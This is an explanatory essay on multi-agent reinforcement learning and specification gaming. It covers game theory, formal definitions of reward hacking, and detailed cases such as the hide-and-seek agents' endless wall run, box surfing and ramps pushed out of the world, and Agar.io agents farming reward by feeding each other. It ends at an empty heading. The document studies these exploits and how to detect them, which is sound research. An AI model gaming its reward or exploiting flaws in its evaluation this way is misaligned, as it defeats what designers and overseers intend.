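# How learned agents exploit simulated multi-agent games, and how constraints, varied scenarios and human inspection expose it

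## How agents learn in simulated multi-agent games

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains computer programs, called agents, to act alongside other agents. Designers build a simulated game, attach a numerical reward to the outcomes they want, and let the agents play it thousands or millions of times. Each agent gradually shifts toward whatever behaviour has earned it reward. Agents trained this way have beaten top professionals at Go and at the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft II. They also quite often earn reward in ways the designers did not anticipate and do not want.

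In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek among movable blocks, ramps and walls. In an early version, the playing field had no edge and the hiders had a head start. According to *AI Finds A Way* by Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), the hiders learned to win every time by grabbing a wall and running backward with it forever, keeping it between themselves and the seekers. The designers then enclosed the field and added a penalty for straying too far outside it. The simulation had worked as coded, but the coded game differed slightly from hide-and-seek, and the hiders had found a sure way to win it.

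### The stochastic game

The standard model of such a contest is the stochastic game, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- a set of n agents;
- a set S of states, where a state is a full description of the game at one moment (positions, speeds, time left);
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ when the agents take the joint action a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
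- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i, which turns what just happened into a number;
- a rule for drawing the starting state.

Most games hide part of the state from the players, so the partially observed version adds an observation for each agent. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) uses Google Research Football, a simulated eleven-a-side match. In its set-up, ten agents on each side control one player each, and the game's own software controls the goalkeepers. At every step, an agent receives 268 numbers describing its player, the ball, the other players and the match, and picks one of 19 actions, such as moving, sprinting, passing or shooting. All the agents act at once. The transition rule then produces the next state, each agent gets a new observation and its own reward, and the cycle repeats until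 the episode (one complete play of the game) ends.

An agent's policy, πᵢ, is its rule for choosing actions: for any history of observations, it gives the probability of each action. Training aims to raise the policy's expected return, the sum of the rewards that agent i collects over an episode, with later rewards counting for less:

Gᵢ = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is the discount factor, usually slightly below 1. At γ = 0.99, a goal scored 100 steps from now is worth about 37% as much as one scored immediately.

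*Existence of Multiagent Equilibria with Limited Agents* (2011) points out that stochastic games include two familiar models as special cases. With a single agent, a stochastic game is a Markov decision process, the usual model for one learner in a fixed world. With a single state, it is a matrix game, the payoff table of introductory game theory. A stochastic game is therefore a collection of payoff tables, one per state, in which the players' choices determine both their rewards and which table they face next.

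The definition does not include the purpose of the game. The designer can express what they want only through the rewards, the transition rule, the actions or the starting states.

### Learning by trial and error

Reinforcement learning usually starts from a nearly random policy. The agent observes the state, acts, and receives a reward and a new state. A learning algorithm then uses that experience to update the policy, and the cycle repeats. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) separates the policy, which picks the actions, from the learning algorithm that changes it.

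In small games, the policy can come from a table with an entry for every state and action. Games like simulated football have too many states for a table, so the policy is a neural network, a formula with thousands or millions of adjustable numerical parameters. One common family of algorithms adjusts these parameters to make an action more likely if it was followed by a better return than expected, and less likely if the return was worse. The learning rate controls the size of each adjustment.

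It is often unclear which action deserves credit for a reward. A goal may owe more to a pass thirty steps earlier than to the shot. The algorithm assigns credit statistically, over a great many episodes, with no check on whether the behaviour was sensible. It therefore reinforces a lucky accident that leads to reward just as it would a clever plan. A hider that happened to drag a wall along while moving away would have stayed hidden a little longer than one that did not, and that small advantage is enough to reinforce the dragging.

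The approach assumes what Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, who wrote the field's main textbook, call the reward hypothesis, which says that a goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. Maisonhaute and colleagues argue that the hypothesis needs extending when there are several agents, because agents that each maximise their own reward may still do badly as a group. How badly they do depends on how their rewards are related.

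### Zero-sum, cooperative and mixed games

In a zero-sum game, one side's gain equals the other's loss. One example is hide-and-seek reduced to a single choice between two rooms. In each cell, the hider's reward comes first.

| | Seeker searches left | Seeker searches right |
|---|---|---|
| **Hider goes left** | −1, +1 | +1, −1 |
| **Hider goes right** | +1, −1 | −1, +1 |

In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. For example, two robots that meet in a corridor can pass each other only if both step to their own left or both step to their own right.

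| | Robot B steps left | Robot B steps right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot A steps left** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Robot A steps right** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Everything else is a mixed game (the literature also uses "general-sum"), where interests partly agree and partly clash. In Chicken, two drivers head straight at each other, and each can stay on course or leave the road. These are Murphy's payoffs:

| | Driver B stays | Driver B leaves |
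|---|---|---|
| **Driver A stays** | 0, 0 | 7, 2 |
| **Driver A leaves** | 2, 7 | 6, 6 |

Team games combine these types. Football is zero-sum between the two sides and cooperative within each.

What counts as playing well, when the answer depends on what everyone else does? The usual answer is an equilibrium: a set of policies from which no agent gains by changing its own policy alone. If Uᵢ is agent i's expected return and π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the other agents, then π is an equilibrium when

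Uᵢ(π′ᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ)

for every agent i and every alternative policy π′ᵢ. John Nash proved in 1950 that every matrix game with finitely many players and actions has at least one, provided that the players may randomise. In the two-room game, both sides choose a room by coin toss and average zero. The corridor has two equally good equilibria, both left and both right, and nothing in the payoffs favours either. Robots that learned different habits will bump into each other, however well each did with its original partner.

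Chicken has three equilibria. In two of them, one driver stays on the road and the other leaves, for payoffs of 7 and 2. In the third, each driver stays with probability one third, which gives each an expected payoff of about 4.67 and kills them both one time in nine. Both would do better than in this third equilibrium if they always left the road, for 6 each, but that is not an equilibrium because either could switch to staying and get 7. The prisoner's dilemma is a starker case, because its only equilibrium, with Murphy's numbers, gives each player −3, although mutual cooperation would give each −1.

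So an equilibrium can be stable but bad. It also depends on the game as coded. If hiders on an endless field always win by running off behind a wall, neither side can gain by changing its policy. This is an equilibrium, so even a flawless learning algorithm could stay there. An equilibrium can also fail to specify what an agent should do in situations that never arise in equilibrium play, and Murphy warns that this causes trouble when agents are still learning or the environment changes.

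### When the other players learn too

A single learner in a fixed world can afford to be slow, because what it learned yesterday still holds. Add a co-player (any other agent in the game, partner or opponent) that is also learning, and this stops being true. From agent i's side, the chance of moving from s to s′ after its own action aᵢ is

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · ∏ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where the sum runs over everything that the co-players might do and the product multiplies the probabilities that their policies πⱼ assign to doing it. The true transition rule T never changes. But the co-players' policies sit inside the formula, so Tᵢ shifts every time one of them updates.

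Suppose that the seeker in the two-room game searches left 70 percent of the time. A hider that always goes right earns 0.4 per game on average, so training pushes the hider toward going right. The seeker then learns to search right, and the same hider policy now earns −1, although the rules have not changed. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) treats this moving-target problem as what distinguishes learning among other learners from learning alone. Murphy notes that even with two players and two actions each, agents that follow their own gradients (each repeatedly adjusting its policy in the direction that most improves its return) can keep reacting to one another indefinitely without settling, though if they do converge, they converge on an equilibrium.

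The simplest training method has each agent treat the others as a fixed part of the environment. Dharna and colleagues recount that agents trained this way defected continuously in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Jakob Foerster and colleagues then built agents that accounted for how their own actions would change the opponent's next learning update. To the researchers' surprise, these agents learned tit-for-tat, which means cooperating first and defecting only after the other player has. What agents learn therefore depends on how the training method handles other players as well as on the payoffs.

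Most of the famous game-playing systems learn through self-play, in which the opponent changes as the agent learns. *Survey of Self-Play in Reinforcement Learning* (DiGiovanni and Zell, 2021) describes this as running an algorithm against copies of itself. In practice, the copies may be current or past ones. Self-play provides opponents at the right level of difficulty without anyone having to find or build them. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go this way over 40 days. David Silver, one of its creators, recalled that it rediscovered the corner openings that human players had refined over centuries, then dropped some of them in favor of its own.

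When one side finds a strategy that works, the other side's old policy stops earning reward, and training pushes that side toward a counter-strategy, which the first side must then learn to beat. Baker and colleagues, who counted six such rounds in hide-and-seek, call this process an autocurriculum, a sequence of increasingly hard tasks that no one designed. Training rewards any strategy that wins, whether it is a clever tactic or exploits a flaw in the physics. If the seekers find a bug that wins games, the hiders come under pressure to counter it, perhaps with a bug of their own.

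The reward curve may not show whether agents are improving. In a zero-sum game, the two sides' rewards cancel out, so the curve can stay flat whether both sides improve at the same pace or neither improves. For this reason, Baker and colleagues consider reward an insufficient measure of progress.

Self-play can also go in circles. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, an agent may switch from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, with each change improving its play against the latest opponent. Many projects therefore train a population of agents, often including saved earlier versions, that play one another, so that a policy has to hold up against all of them. Murphy gives AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II player, as an example. A population varies the opponents but not the simulator, so all the agents still train with the same simulator flaws.

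### Why designers use simulators, and what simulators leave out

Learning by trial and error takes many trials, which simulation can run quickly. The hide-and-seek agents took 132.3 million episodes to reach the fourth of their six stages, which the simulation ran in 34 hours, or roughly 1,080 games a second. Children playing one-minute games around the clock would need about 250 years to play that many. Simulated games are also cheap to run and safe, because an untrained policy acts almost at random, which is harmless on a screen but expensive or even dangerous on a physical robot.

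The drawback is that a programmer has to write the simulated world, and the agent is bound only by the limits the code enforces. In a real playground, fences and fatigue limit how far children can run, and the children understand that running to the next town doesn't count as hiding. Dharna and colleagues observe that designers tend to assume an agent will approach a task roughly as a person would, so they don't spell out constraints that people follow through common sense.

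The best reason to doubt that a more careful designer could write down everything comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), which treats the individual bugs in such cases as symptoms of a failure of abstraction. A designer works from assumptions about how the simulated world behaves. The dangerous assumptions mostly concern details the designer never thought of, so it is hard to notice that they are missing from a list.

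Fast simulation makes these gaps matter more. A quirk that shows up once in ten million games would almost never come up on a playground, but at 1,080 games a second it turns up in under three hours. If exploiting it raises an agent's reward, training reinforces that behavior. Better algorithms may also make the problem worse, since Krakovna and colleagues point out that a strong learner can find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would have missed.

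### Where the record of exploits comes from

For a long time, researchers mostly shared stories of agents exploiting bugs by word of mouth. Such a run looks like wasted time to the people doing the experiment, so they fix the bug and report only the run that worked. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) was written to preserve these stories from one field. Digital evolution copies programs with random changes and, in its engineering uses, keeps those that score best on a fitness function, which plays the part that reward plays here. The paper contains 32 first-hand anecdotes, chosen from 90 submissions and representing the work of more than 50 researchers. Some describe happy surprises, while others involve fitness functions that measured the wrong thing or programs that found bugs nobody knew about.

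Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind keeps a running list of examples of what she and her colleagues call specification gaming, behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the intended outcome. By April 2020 the list had around 60 examples. The newest collection, by Dharna and colleagues, extends the 2018 project to the rest of machine learning. Its 26 anecdotes come from the work of more than 100 researchers. Sixteen are newly documented, and the other ten come from interviews, papers and blog posts.

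These collections are good evidence that a behaviour happened, and often of how somebody noticed it, but they don't show how common it is. The editors asked for surprising stories and kept the best, and nobody knows how many uneventful training runs there were for each one. The three efforts are also not independent, since Lehman, Clune and Krakovna all co-wrote the 2026 collection. Most of the cases involve a single agent. Only a handful of the 2026 anecdotes describe exploits in simulated games with several learning agents, and one of these is about the wall-carrying hiders. The research paper on hide-and-seek mentions their escape only in part of one sentence near the end.

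## What makes a solution degenerate

The hiders who ran off behind a wall won every game, so calling their strategy a failure requires a standard other than the reward. That standard is the intended game, which is the game the designer had in mind, including its unwritten rules. The implemented game consists of the physics, rules and rewards in the code. A degenerate solution is a strategy, or set of strategies, that does well in the implemented game but poorly by the standard of the intended one.

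Degeneracy is easy to describe but hard to define precisely. Most of the formal work deals with a single agent, where the problem is called reward hacking, and most of the difficulties already appear there.

### Hackable rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare a true reward, which scores what the designer actually wants, with a proxy reward, the measurable stand-in used in training. Write P(π) for a policy's expected return under the proxy and V(π) for its expected return under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the agent has policies π and π′ available such that

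P(π′) > P(π) and V(π′) < V(π).

In other words, some change of policy raises the score and makes the result worse.

Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that gives 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is safe, even though it leaves out the kitchen, because a plan with a higher proxy score is never worse for the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic alone at 1 and cleaning the other two rooms at 0, while the owner values those plans at 1 and 2.

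Small changes in what the owner wants can also turn a safe proxy into a hackable one. A proxy that gives 1 point for each room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy is hackable, because the robot scores more for the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) than for the kitchen alone.

This robot has only eight possible plans. Training can adjust a typical learned policy's action probabilities by tiny amounts, and for such policies almost no proxies are safe. The theorem applies when the available policies include an open set, roughly a region in which the agent can nudge its action probabilities in any direction. In that case, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all the policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same return. This holds whatever the environment's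 rules are, even if one considers only near-optimal policies or only nearly deterministic ones.

The reason is that expected return is linear in how often the policy visits each state-action pair, with later visits counting for less. It is the sum of these visit frequencies, each multiplied by the pair's reward. A linear function rises fastest in one fixed direction. Unless that direction is the same for both rewards, some small step raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, and in an open set every small step is available.

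Skalse and colleagues proved that for any finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that neither copies the true ranking nor treats all policies alike. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) later added a small missing condition, that the policies' visit frequencies must not all lie on a single line. However, proving that such a proxy exists does not give the designer a way to find it.

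Both theorems assume a single agent and finitely many states and actions. The original definition of "hackable" requires only that a harmful step exist, whether or not training ever takes it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger version, summarising the definition as covering cases where optimising the proxy strictly lowers true performance. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict about what counts as unhackable. A dishwashing robot's reward would count as hackable because some conceivable policy solves climate change and leaves the dishes dirty.

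### Starting from a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start instead from a policy that already behaves acceptably. They call it the base policy; "reference policy" is the more common term. A reward counts as a proxy only if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy ends up with a lower true return than the reference:

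V(π) < V(π_ref).

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that nobody would choose in good faith, such as the true reward with its sign flipped. The threshold means a mediocre result doesn't count as hacking.

One of their tests uses a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving the two are correlated. When the researchers optimised for speed, the autonomous cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the highway flowed freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward fell from about −2,300 under the reference policy to about −57,400. In all five environments, optimising the proxy without a safeguard pushed the true return below that of the reference policy.

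*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict than the earlier one. It is also more useful for judging an actual training run, because it concerns what a policy did. However, somebody has to supply the reference. Training starts from random play, and almost anything is better than that, so most exploits would pass if random play were the reference. A game designer needs a stronger reference, such as recorded human games or a competent hand-written player.

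### From one agent to several

Neither definition covers the case where several agents learn at once, each with its own reward. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, shows that if all the agents share one reward, see the full state and take orders from a central controller, the game is a single-agent problem in which an action is a list of everyone's moves. The game is also a single-agent problem for any one agent whose co-players are fixed.

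When each agent has its own reward and all of them are learning, "raising the proxy return" is ambiguous because it doesn't specify whose return. The total can't be used in a zero-sum game like hide-and-seek, since it never changes. A high return for one side may reflect a strong policy or a weak opponent. Garrido-Merchán calls return against the training opponents "a measure of the pair and not of the policy".

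A designer who picks a reward for one agent gets, at best, the policy that maximises it, but a designer who picks a set of rewards for several agents gets, at best, an equilibrium. Economists study this problem as mechanism design, working back from the behaviour they want to rules that produce it. Rules are incentive compatible if nobody gains by departing from the intended behaviour, and Garrido-Merchán treats reward hacking as the result of rules that are not incentive compatible.

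The second-price auction, a standard example of rules that work, gives the item to the highest bidder, who pays the second-highest bid. Against a rival bid of 7, a bidder who values the item at 10 wins by honestly bidding 10 and comes out 3 ahead. Bidding 12 gives the same result, and bidding 5 loses the item. A bidder who values it at 5 could win by bidding 8, but would then pay 7 and lose 2. Honest bidding is best whatever the rival does, so a lone bidder has nothing to exploit. But rules that no agent can exploit alone can still fail against a pair. If the rival agrees to bid nothing, the bidder who values the item at 10 gains 10 instead of 3, and the rival, who would have lost anyway, gives up nothing.

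The following working definition extends the idea to games. It is a tool for sorting cases and has no theorem behind it. A set of policies, one for each agent, is a degenerate solution if it meets three conditions:

1. It is stable under training. No agent would gain noticeably by switching, on its own, to another policy that training is likely to find.
2. It pays. At least one agent earns as much under the coded rewards as it would if everyone played in the intended way, or more.
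3. It is poor by the standard of the intended game. The designer would rank it below some reference way of playing.

The endless wall run meets all three conditions. The seekers cannot counter it, the hiders win every time, and it would not satisfy anyone who wanted to see hide-and-seek.

The stability condition refers to what training is likely to find because learners don't search everything. An exploit can last for millions of games if the opponents never find an existing counter. Once they do, the exploit can disappear without the designer changing anything. An exploit found by a single agent in a fixed world, however, keeps working until somebody changes the code.

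### Flawed rewards and loose environments

Dharna and colleagues sort their cases by whether the gap between the two games lies in the reward or in the rest of the code. If the reward is flawed, agents can score highly through behaviour that the rules allow but that misses the underlying goal. If the environment is under-constrained, the reward may be reasonable, but a glitch or an omission lets agents skip the challenge. Designers usually correct a flawed reward by writing a new one, and an under-constrained environment by fixing the bug or adding an explicit rule.

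Dharna and colleagues call the boundary between environment flaws and reward flaws "necessarily fuzzy", because rewards and constraints jointly specify a task. In practice, they often classify a flaw by how it was fixed. They count the wall run as an environment flaw because its designers changed both the playing field and the reward, but remark that they could easily have classified it as a reward flaw. In an early version of a StarCraft II benchmark, agents learned to leave the area in which they had control, so that the game's built-in AI took over and fought for them. The benchmark's designers changed how the boundary of that area worked. If the designers had penalised the agents for leaving instead, Dharna and colleagues would have counted the same behaviour as a reward flaw.

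*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to transition rules. Two rules are exploitable if some pair of policies ranks in opposite orders under them. Any such reversal can also be reproduced as reward hacking, by holding the transition rule fixed and choosing a suitable second reward. The converse fails because, if the reward and the policies both ignore the state, changing the transition rule cannot change any policy's score, but changing the reward still can. It therefore makes sense to treat "reward flaw" and "environment flaw" as advice about where to make the repair.

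A result from the same work helps explain why isolated bugs do so much damage. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest difference between the simulated and true transition probabilities in any situation, on a scale from 0 to 1. Let H = 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so H is roughly the number of steps ahead that matter to the agent. Then one policy cannot score more than about δH² above another in the simulator and also more than about δH² below it under the true rules. With δ = 0.001 and γ = 0.9, that limit is 0.1 out of a maximum return of 10. With γ = 0.99, it is 10 out of 100, so the limit allows much larger errors for agents that give more weight to distant rewards.

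Now suppose the simulator is perfect except in one position, where it launches a box that should have stayed put. In that position the simulated and true outcomes have nothing in common, so δ is 1 and the limit is useless for any agent that looks more than about one step ahead. The theorem covers only a single agent with finitely many states, but it suggests that a simulator that is accurate nearly everywhere offers little protection against an agent that can seek out the one position where it is wrong.

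### Failures that resemble degenerate solutions

An agent that has failed to learn also plays badly, but it usually earns little reward. In a zero-sum game, the reward curve may not show this weakness, so Garrido-Merchán proposes training a new opponent solely to beat the agent and measuring how much the opponent gains. It would gain a lot against a weak hider, but nothing against one that is running away forever behind a wall.

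A poor equilibrium is harder to tell apart, because it is stable as well. The classic example is the stag hunt, in which two hunters must each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare, which one can catch alone. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, use payoffs like these:

| | Hunter B: stag | Hunter B: hare |
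|---|---|---|
| **Hunter A: stag** | 4, 4 | −10, 3 |
| **Hunter A: hare** | 3, −10 | 1, 1 |

It is an equilibrium for both hunters to hunt stag, and also for both to hunt hare. If B hunts stag with probability p, A's expected payoff is 4p − 10(1 − p) = 14p − 10 from hunting stag and 3p + (1 − p) = 2p + 1 from hunting hare. Stag is better only if p is above 11/12, or about 92 percent. If both hunters start below that level, each learns to hunt hare more often, which further lowers the other's expected payoff from stag.

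When starting probabilities are drawn at random, both hunters start below the threshold 84 percent of the time. Simple gradient learning therefore reaches the good equilibrium in at most 16 percent of runs. Tang and colleagues prove the general form of this bound. If a lone stag hunter loses 100 instead of 10, the bound drops to about 2 percent. They also ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, ten times at each of four penalties between 5 and 100. It rarely reached the good equilibrium, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

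Hunting hare is stable but not degenerate. It fails the second condition because each hunter earns 1, while the intended play would earn each of them 4. The coded rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but the learners didn't reach the better one. *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2018) uses the term "coordination failure" for agents that clash although their goals may be compatible.

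The distinction matters because the repairs differ. Tang and colleagues kept the game and changed the search. They trained agents on many copies of the game with randomly altered payoffs, then tested the resulting strategies in the original. For the stag hunt, they proved that training on N altered copies finds the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6ᴺ, which is over 99 percent for ten copies. This method would not fix hide-and-seek on an endless field, because a better search would find the wall run sooner.

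This confusion can't arise in a two-sided zero-sum game. The two sides can't both earn less than they would in the intended play, so the second condition always holds. In mixed games, whether a strategy is an exploit can depend on what the designer wanted. In Chicken, a driver who always stays on the road can earn 7, while each driver earns 6 if both leave. Always staying is an exploit if the designer wanted a way for two cars to pass safely, but ordinary good play if the designer wanted a game about nerve.

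Overfitting also differs from degeneracy. An overfitted agent plays acceptably with the co-players it trained with but badly with others, whereas the wall run works against any seeker.

### Surprises that the designer welcomes

Many strange moves are good play. In the second game of its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, DeepMind's AlphaGo played its 37th move, a shoulder hit, on the fifth line from the edge. Players learn as children to place shoulder hits on the third or fourth line. According to Dharna and colleagues, David Silver remembers players wondering whether the operator had made a mistake. AlphaGo followed the rules of Go, which are complete, and its designers wanted it to win under them, so the implemented game was the intended game. The move departed only from human custom, which is not part of the rules.

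The poker program Libratus, which beat top professionals in 2017, is a similar case. Players usually bet between a quarter of the pot and the whole pot. Noam Brown, who led the team, recalls the program sometimes betting around 10,000 dollars when the pot held 100 or 200. Many strong players had avoided such overbets because they associated them with bad play, but high-stakes players have since adopted them. The overbets would have been legitimate even if nobody had copied them, because they were legal bets that won money at poker.

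In hide-and-seek, seekers learned to use ramps to get over walls, and later learned to ride on top of boxes, a trick known as box surfing that relies on a quirk in how agents move. No one programmed either behaviour, both use objects that the designers supplied, and the same reward reinforced both. According to Dharna and colleagues, the designers hoped for inventive strategies that a person might try, without exploiting flaws in the physics engine. If someone corrected the physics, a ramp would still get a seeker over a wall, but box surfing would stop working. Correcting the suspected flaw and seeing whether the strategy still works is a fairly good test of whether it is degenerate, provided that everyone agrees on what a correction would be.

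Tang and colleagues trained agents on a two-player version of Agar.io, an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. In one setting, an agent earned reward for any mass it ate, including its partner's, and received no penalty for mass it lost. Some agents learned to take turns feeding each other. One split itself into pieces and let the other eat some of them, then they swapped roles, and each meal earned a reward. The researchers named the strategy Perpetual, after the perpetual motion machine, and presented it as a novel emergent behaviour. Their best agents combined this mutual feeding with joint hunting and scored 8.9, against 3.3 for a standard population-based method.

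A designer who wanted the agents to gather as much mass as possible would probably regard the mutual feeding as reward farming. But it fit the goal of Tang and colleagues, who wanted to discover diverse strategies with high payoffs.

### Is the label arbitrary?

A sceptic could argue from the Agar.io case that designers form their intent only after being surprised, and that "degenerate" means little more than that the designer was annoyed. In hide-and-seek, for example, nobody told the seekers not to surf on boxes. The designers decided that it was against the spirit of the game after watching them do it, and might have called it creative if they had liked it.

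Designers don't start with a complete list of forbidden behaviour, as the sceptic says, but the definitions only require them to judge which of two ways of playing is better. People can often do this for cases they have never thought about. If someone had asked the hide-and-seek team before the first run whether carrying a wall toward the horizon forever would be a good game of hide-and-seek, they would probably have said no without much hesitation.

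This reply can also be tested by describing a behaviour to people who know the game but not the results, and seeing whether they agree with the designers and with one another. If the label were arbitrary, their judgments should vary widely. Agreement would be stronger evidence than the designers' own later accounts, including the report, which appeared years after the surfing, that they wanted humanlike strategies.

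Some cases would remain unsettled because the designer had no view in advance. Calling a solution degenerate in those cases means deciding what the game should be. Designers can make such cases rarer by choosing the reference play before training, as the definition by Laidlaw and colleagues encourages. One written sentence, such as "a strategy counts if it would work with real boxes on a real floor", would have settled the surfing case. For Agar.io, someone would still have to decide whether passing the same mass back and forth counts as eating.

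## Exploiting the scoring rule and the simulator

Most accounts of exploits in multi-agent games are only a paragraph or two long. Hide-and-seek is the exception, because its designers published the rules, the reward and the point in training at which each new strategy appeared. The project also had both kinds of problem, faulty physics and missing rules.

### The hide-and-seek experiment

Baker and colleagues set one to three hiders against one to three seekers among randomly placed walls and rooms. Each game had two movable ramps and three to nine movable boxes. The physics engine MuJoCo simulated how solid objects moved and collided. Each agent was a sphere that could push itself in any direction, turn, grab an object in front of it, and lock objects in place. Only the team that had locked an object could unlock it.

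A game lasted 240 steps. For the first 96 (40 percent), nobody earned any reward and the seekers could not move, which gave the hiders time to prepare. In each of the remaining 144 steps, the hiders received +1 if no seeker could see any of them and −1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. If the seekers never saw a hider, the hiders therefore finished with 144 points and the seekers with −144. No part of the reward depended on touching a box, moving a ramp or building anything.

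The agents learned by self-play. Their behavior went through six stages, each later one a response to the one before. The published learning curves average three independent training runs.

| Stage | Episodes so far (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|---|
| Running and chasing | from the start | Hiders flee, seekers pursue |
| Fort building | 25 million | Hiders push boxes together or against walls, lock them, and sit inside |
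| Ramp use | 100 million | Seekers drag a ramp to the fort and jump in |
| Ramp defence | 110 million | Hiders first drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
| Box surfing | 380 million | Seekers ride on top of a box to the fort and jump in |
| Surf defence | later still | Hiders lock the boxes as well as the ramps before the seekers can move |

These counts are rough, and the team's separate timing test took about 20 percent more episodes to reach ramp defence.

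The designers had hoped for behaviour like the first four stages, and they expected the fourth, ramp defence, to be the last because the seekers could not unlock the ramps, their only tool for getting over a wall. After another 270 million episodes, however, the seekers began riding on boxes to reach the hiders.

This was probably not a fluke, since the team also got all six stages in two other versions of the game with less variety in team size or boxes. Outside confirmation is more limited. *Replication of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the "Hide and Seek" Problem* (2023) reproduced running, chasing and fort building with agents that could fly. But it left out ramps, which flying agents don't need, so it could not have confirmed box surfing. It also rewarded the hiders directly for blocking doors and windows, so its forts are weaker evidence than the original ones, which agents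 built without any such reward.

### Where the physics went wrong

To surf, a seeker drags a box next to one of the locked ramps, climbs the ramp, and jumps onto the box. It then grabs the box underneath it, pushes itself toward the fort, and rides the box until it can jump inside.

Nobody can move a real crate this way. If you stand on a crate and push it forward with your feet, it pushes you backward equally hard, and the two forces cancel out for you and the crate together. To move, you need to push against something else, such as the floor. The hide-and-seek agents didn't need to, because their movement action applied a force to their own bodies without pushing against anything, even when they weren't touching the ground. A box in their grip moved with them.

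The shortcut is reasonable for an agent on the floor, where a force with no physical source approximates feet pushing against the ground. It fails only when the agent stands on a movable object while holding on to it. The designers had no particular reason to test that position, which probably almost never occurred until seekers learned to climb ramps.

The hiders also found a physics flaw. Dharna and colleagues report that hiders pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, so that it passed through the wall and out of the game. The accounts attribute this to MuJoCo's handling of contact but give no details. It probably happened because physics engines advance time in small steps. Two solid objects can overlap at the end of a step, and the engine then has to push them apart. Lehman and colleagues describe simulated soft robots that exploited this correction. The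 robots evolved bodies so small that the simulator took larger steps, which let them sink slightly into the floor between steps and get pushed upward each time. When a ramp is wedged into a corner, the engine pushes it away from two walls while an agent is still pushing it in, so it could plausibly end up on the wrong side.

Pushing a ramp out of the world is a better defence than locking it, because the seekers can still climb a locked ramp, which is how box surfing starts. If both ramps are gone, the seekers can't jump into the fort or get onto a box in the usual way.

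The endless run behind a wall involved no physics error, and the designers stopped it themselves. They left box surfing in the game, and the hiders learned to counter it by locking the boxes during the preparation phase. Dharna and colleagues mention no patch for the vanishing ramps, which a seeker can't fetch from the far side of a wall.

The hiders' defence against surfing only partly worked. Teams of two locked 25 percent more boxes than a lone hider, and teams of three locked 36 percent more, but Baker and colleagues note that teams of one or two often ran out of time. The hiders' average reward kept falling even after they discovered the defence. The bug in how agents move also changed how the hiders played, although they never exploited it, because they now spent their preparation time locking boxes that would otherwise have posed no threat.

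### Guarding the food by imprisoning the thieves

Another variant from the same project shows what can happen when the simulated physics works as intended. Three hiders had to protect 50 pellets of food from two seekers in a walled area with seven long boxes. Each pellet that a seeker collected gave the seekers 3 points and took 3 from the hiders. Only the hiders could move for the first 100 of the 200 steps, and only the seekers could move for the last 60, so the hiders needed a barrier that would hold while they could not move.

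During the preparation phase, two hiders pushed the motionless seekers into a corner. The third hider followed at a distance and, once the other two had moved out of the way, walled the seekers in with a box. Sometimes the hiders added a second box to make sure. The team had expected them to build a large fort around the food.

This strategy won because the food lay scattered over a large central square, which would take many boxes to enclose, while enclosing two seekers in a corner takes only one or two. Trapped seekers collect no food, so the hiders score zero, which is the best score available to them.

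The hiders also received a penalty for standing too close to the outer wall after the preparation phase, and the team tested two changes to it. Without the penalty, the hiders learned the trap in half the training time, and one of them stayed inside with the trapped seekers. With the penalty in force for the whole game, learning took twice as long, and the hiders held a long box like a pole to push the seekers into the corner from a distance. The hiders trapped the seekers in all three versions.

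Whether this is degenerate depends on the intended game. Children playing hide-and-seek would object, because the player who is counting with eyes closed is off limits. Baker and colleagues regretted the missing forts but presented the trap as sophisticated teamwork. A rule against moving a frozen opponent would have settled the question, but apparently nobody thought of it until the hiders started pushing the seekers.

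### Letting the enemy recharge

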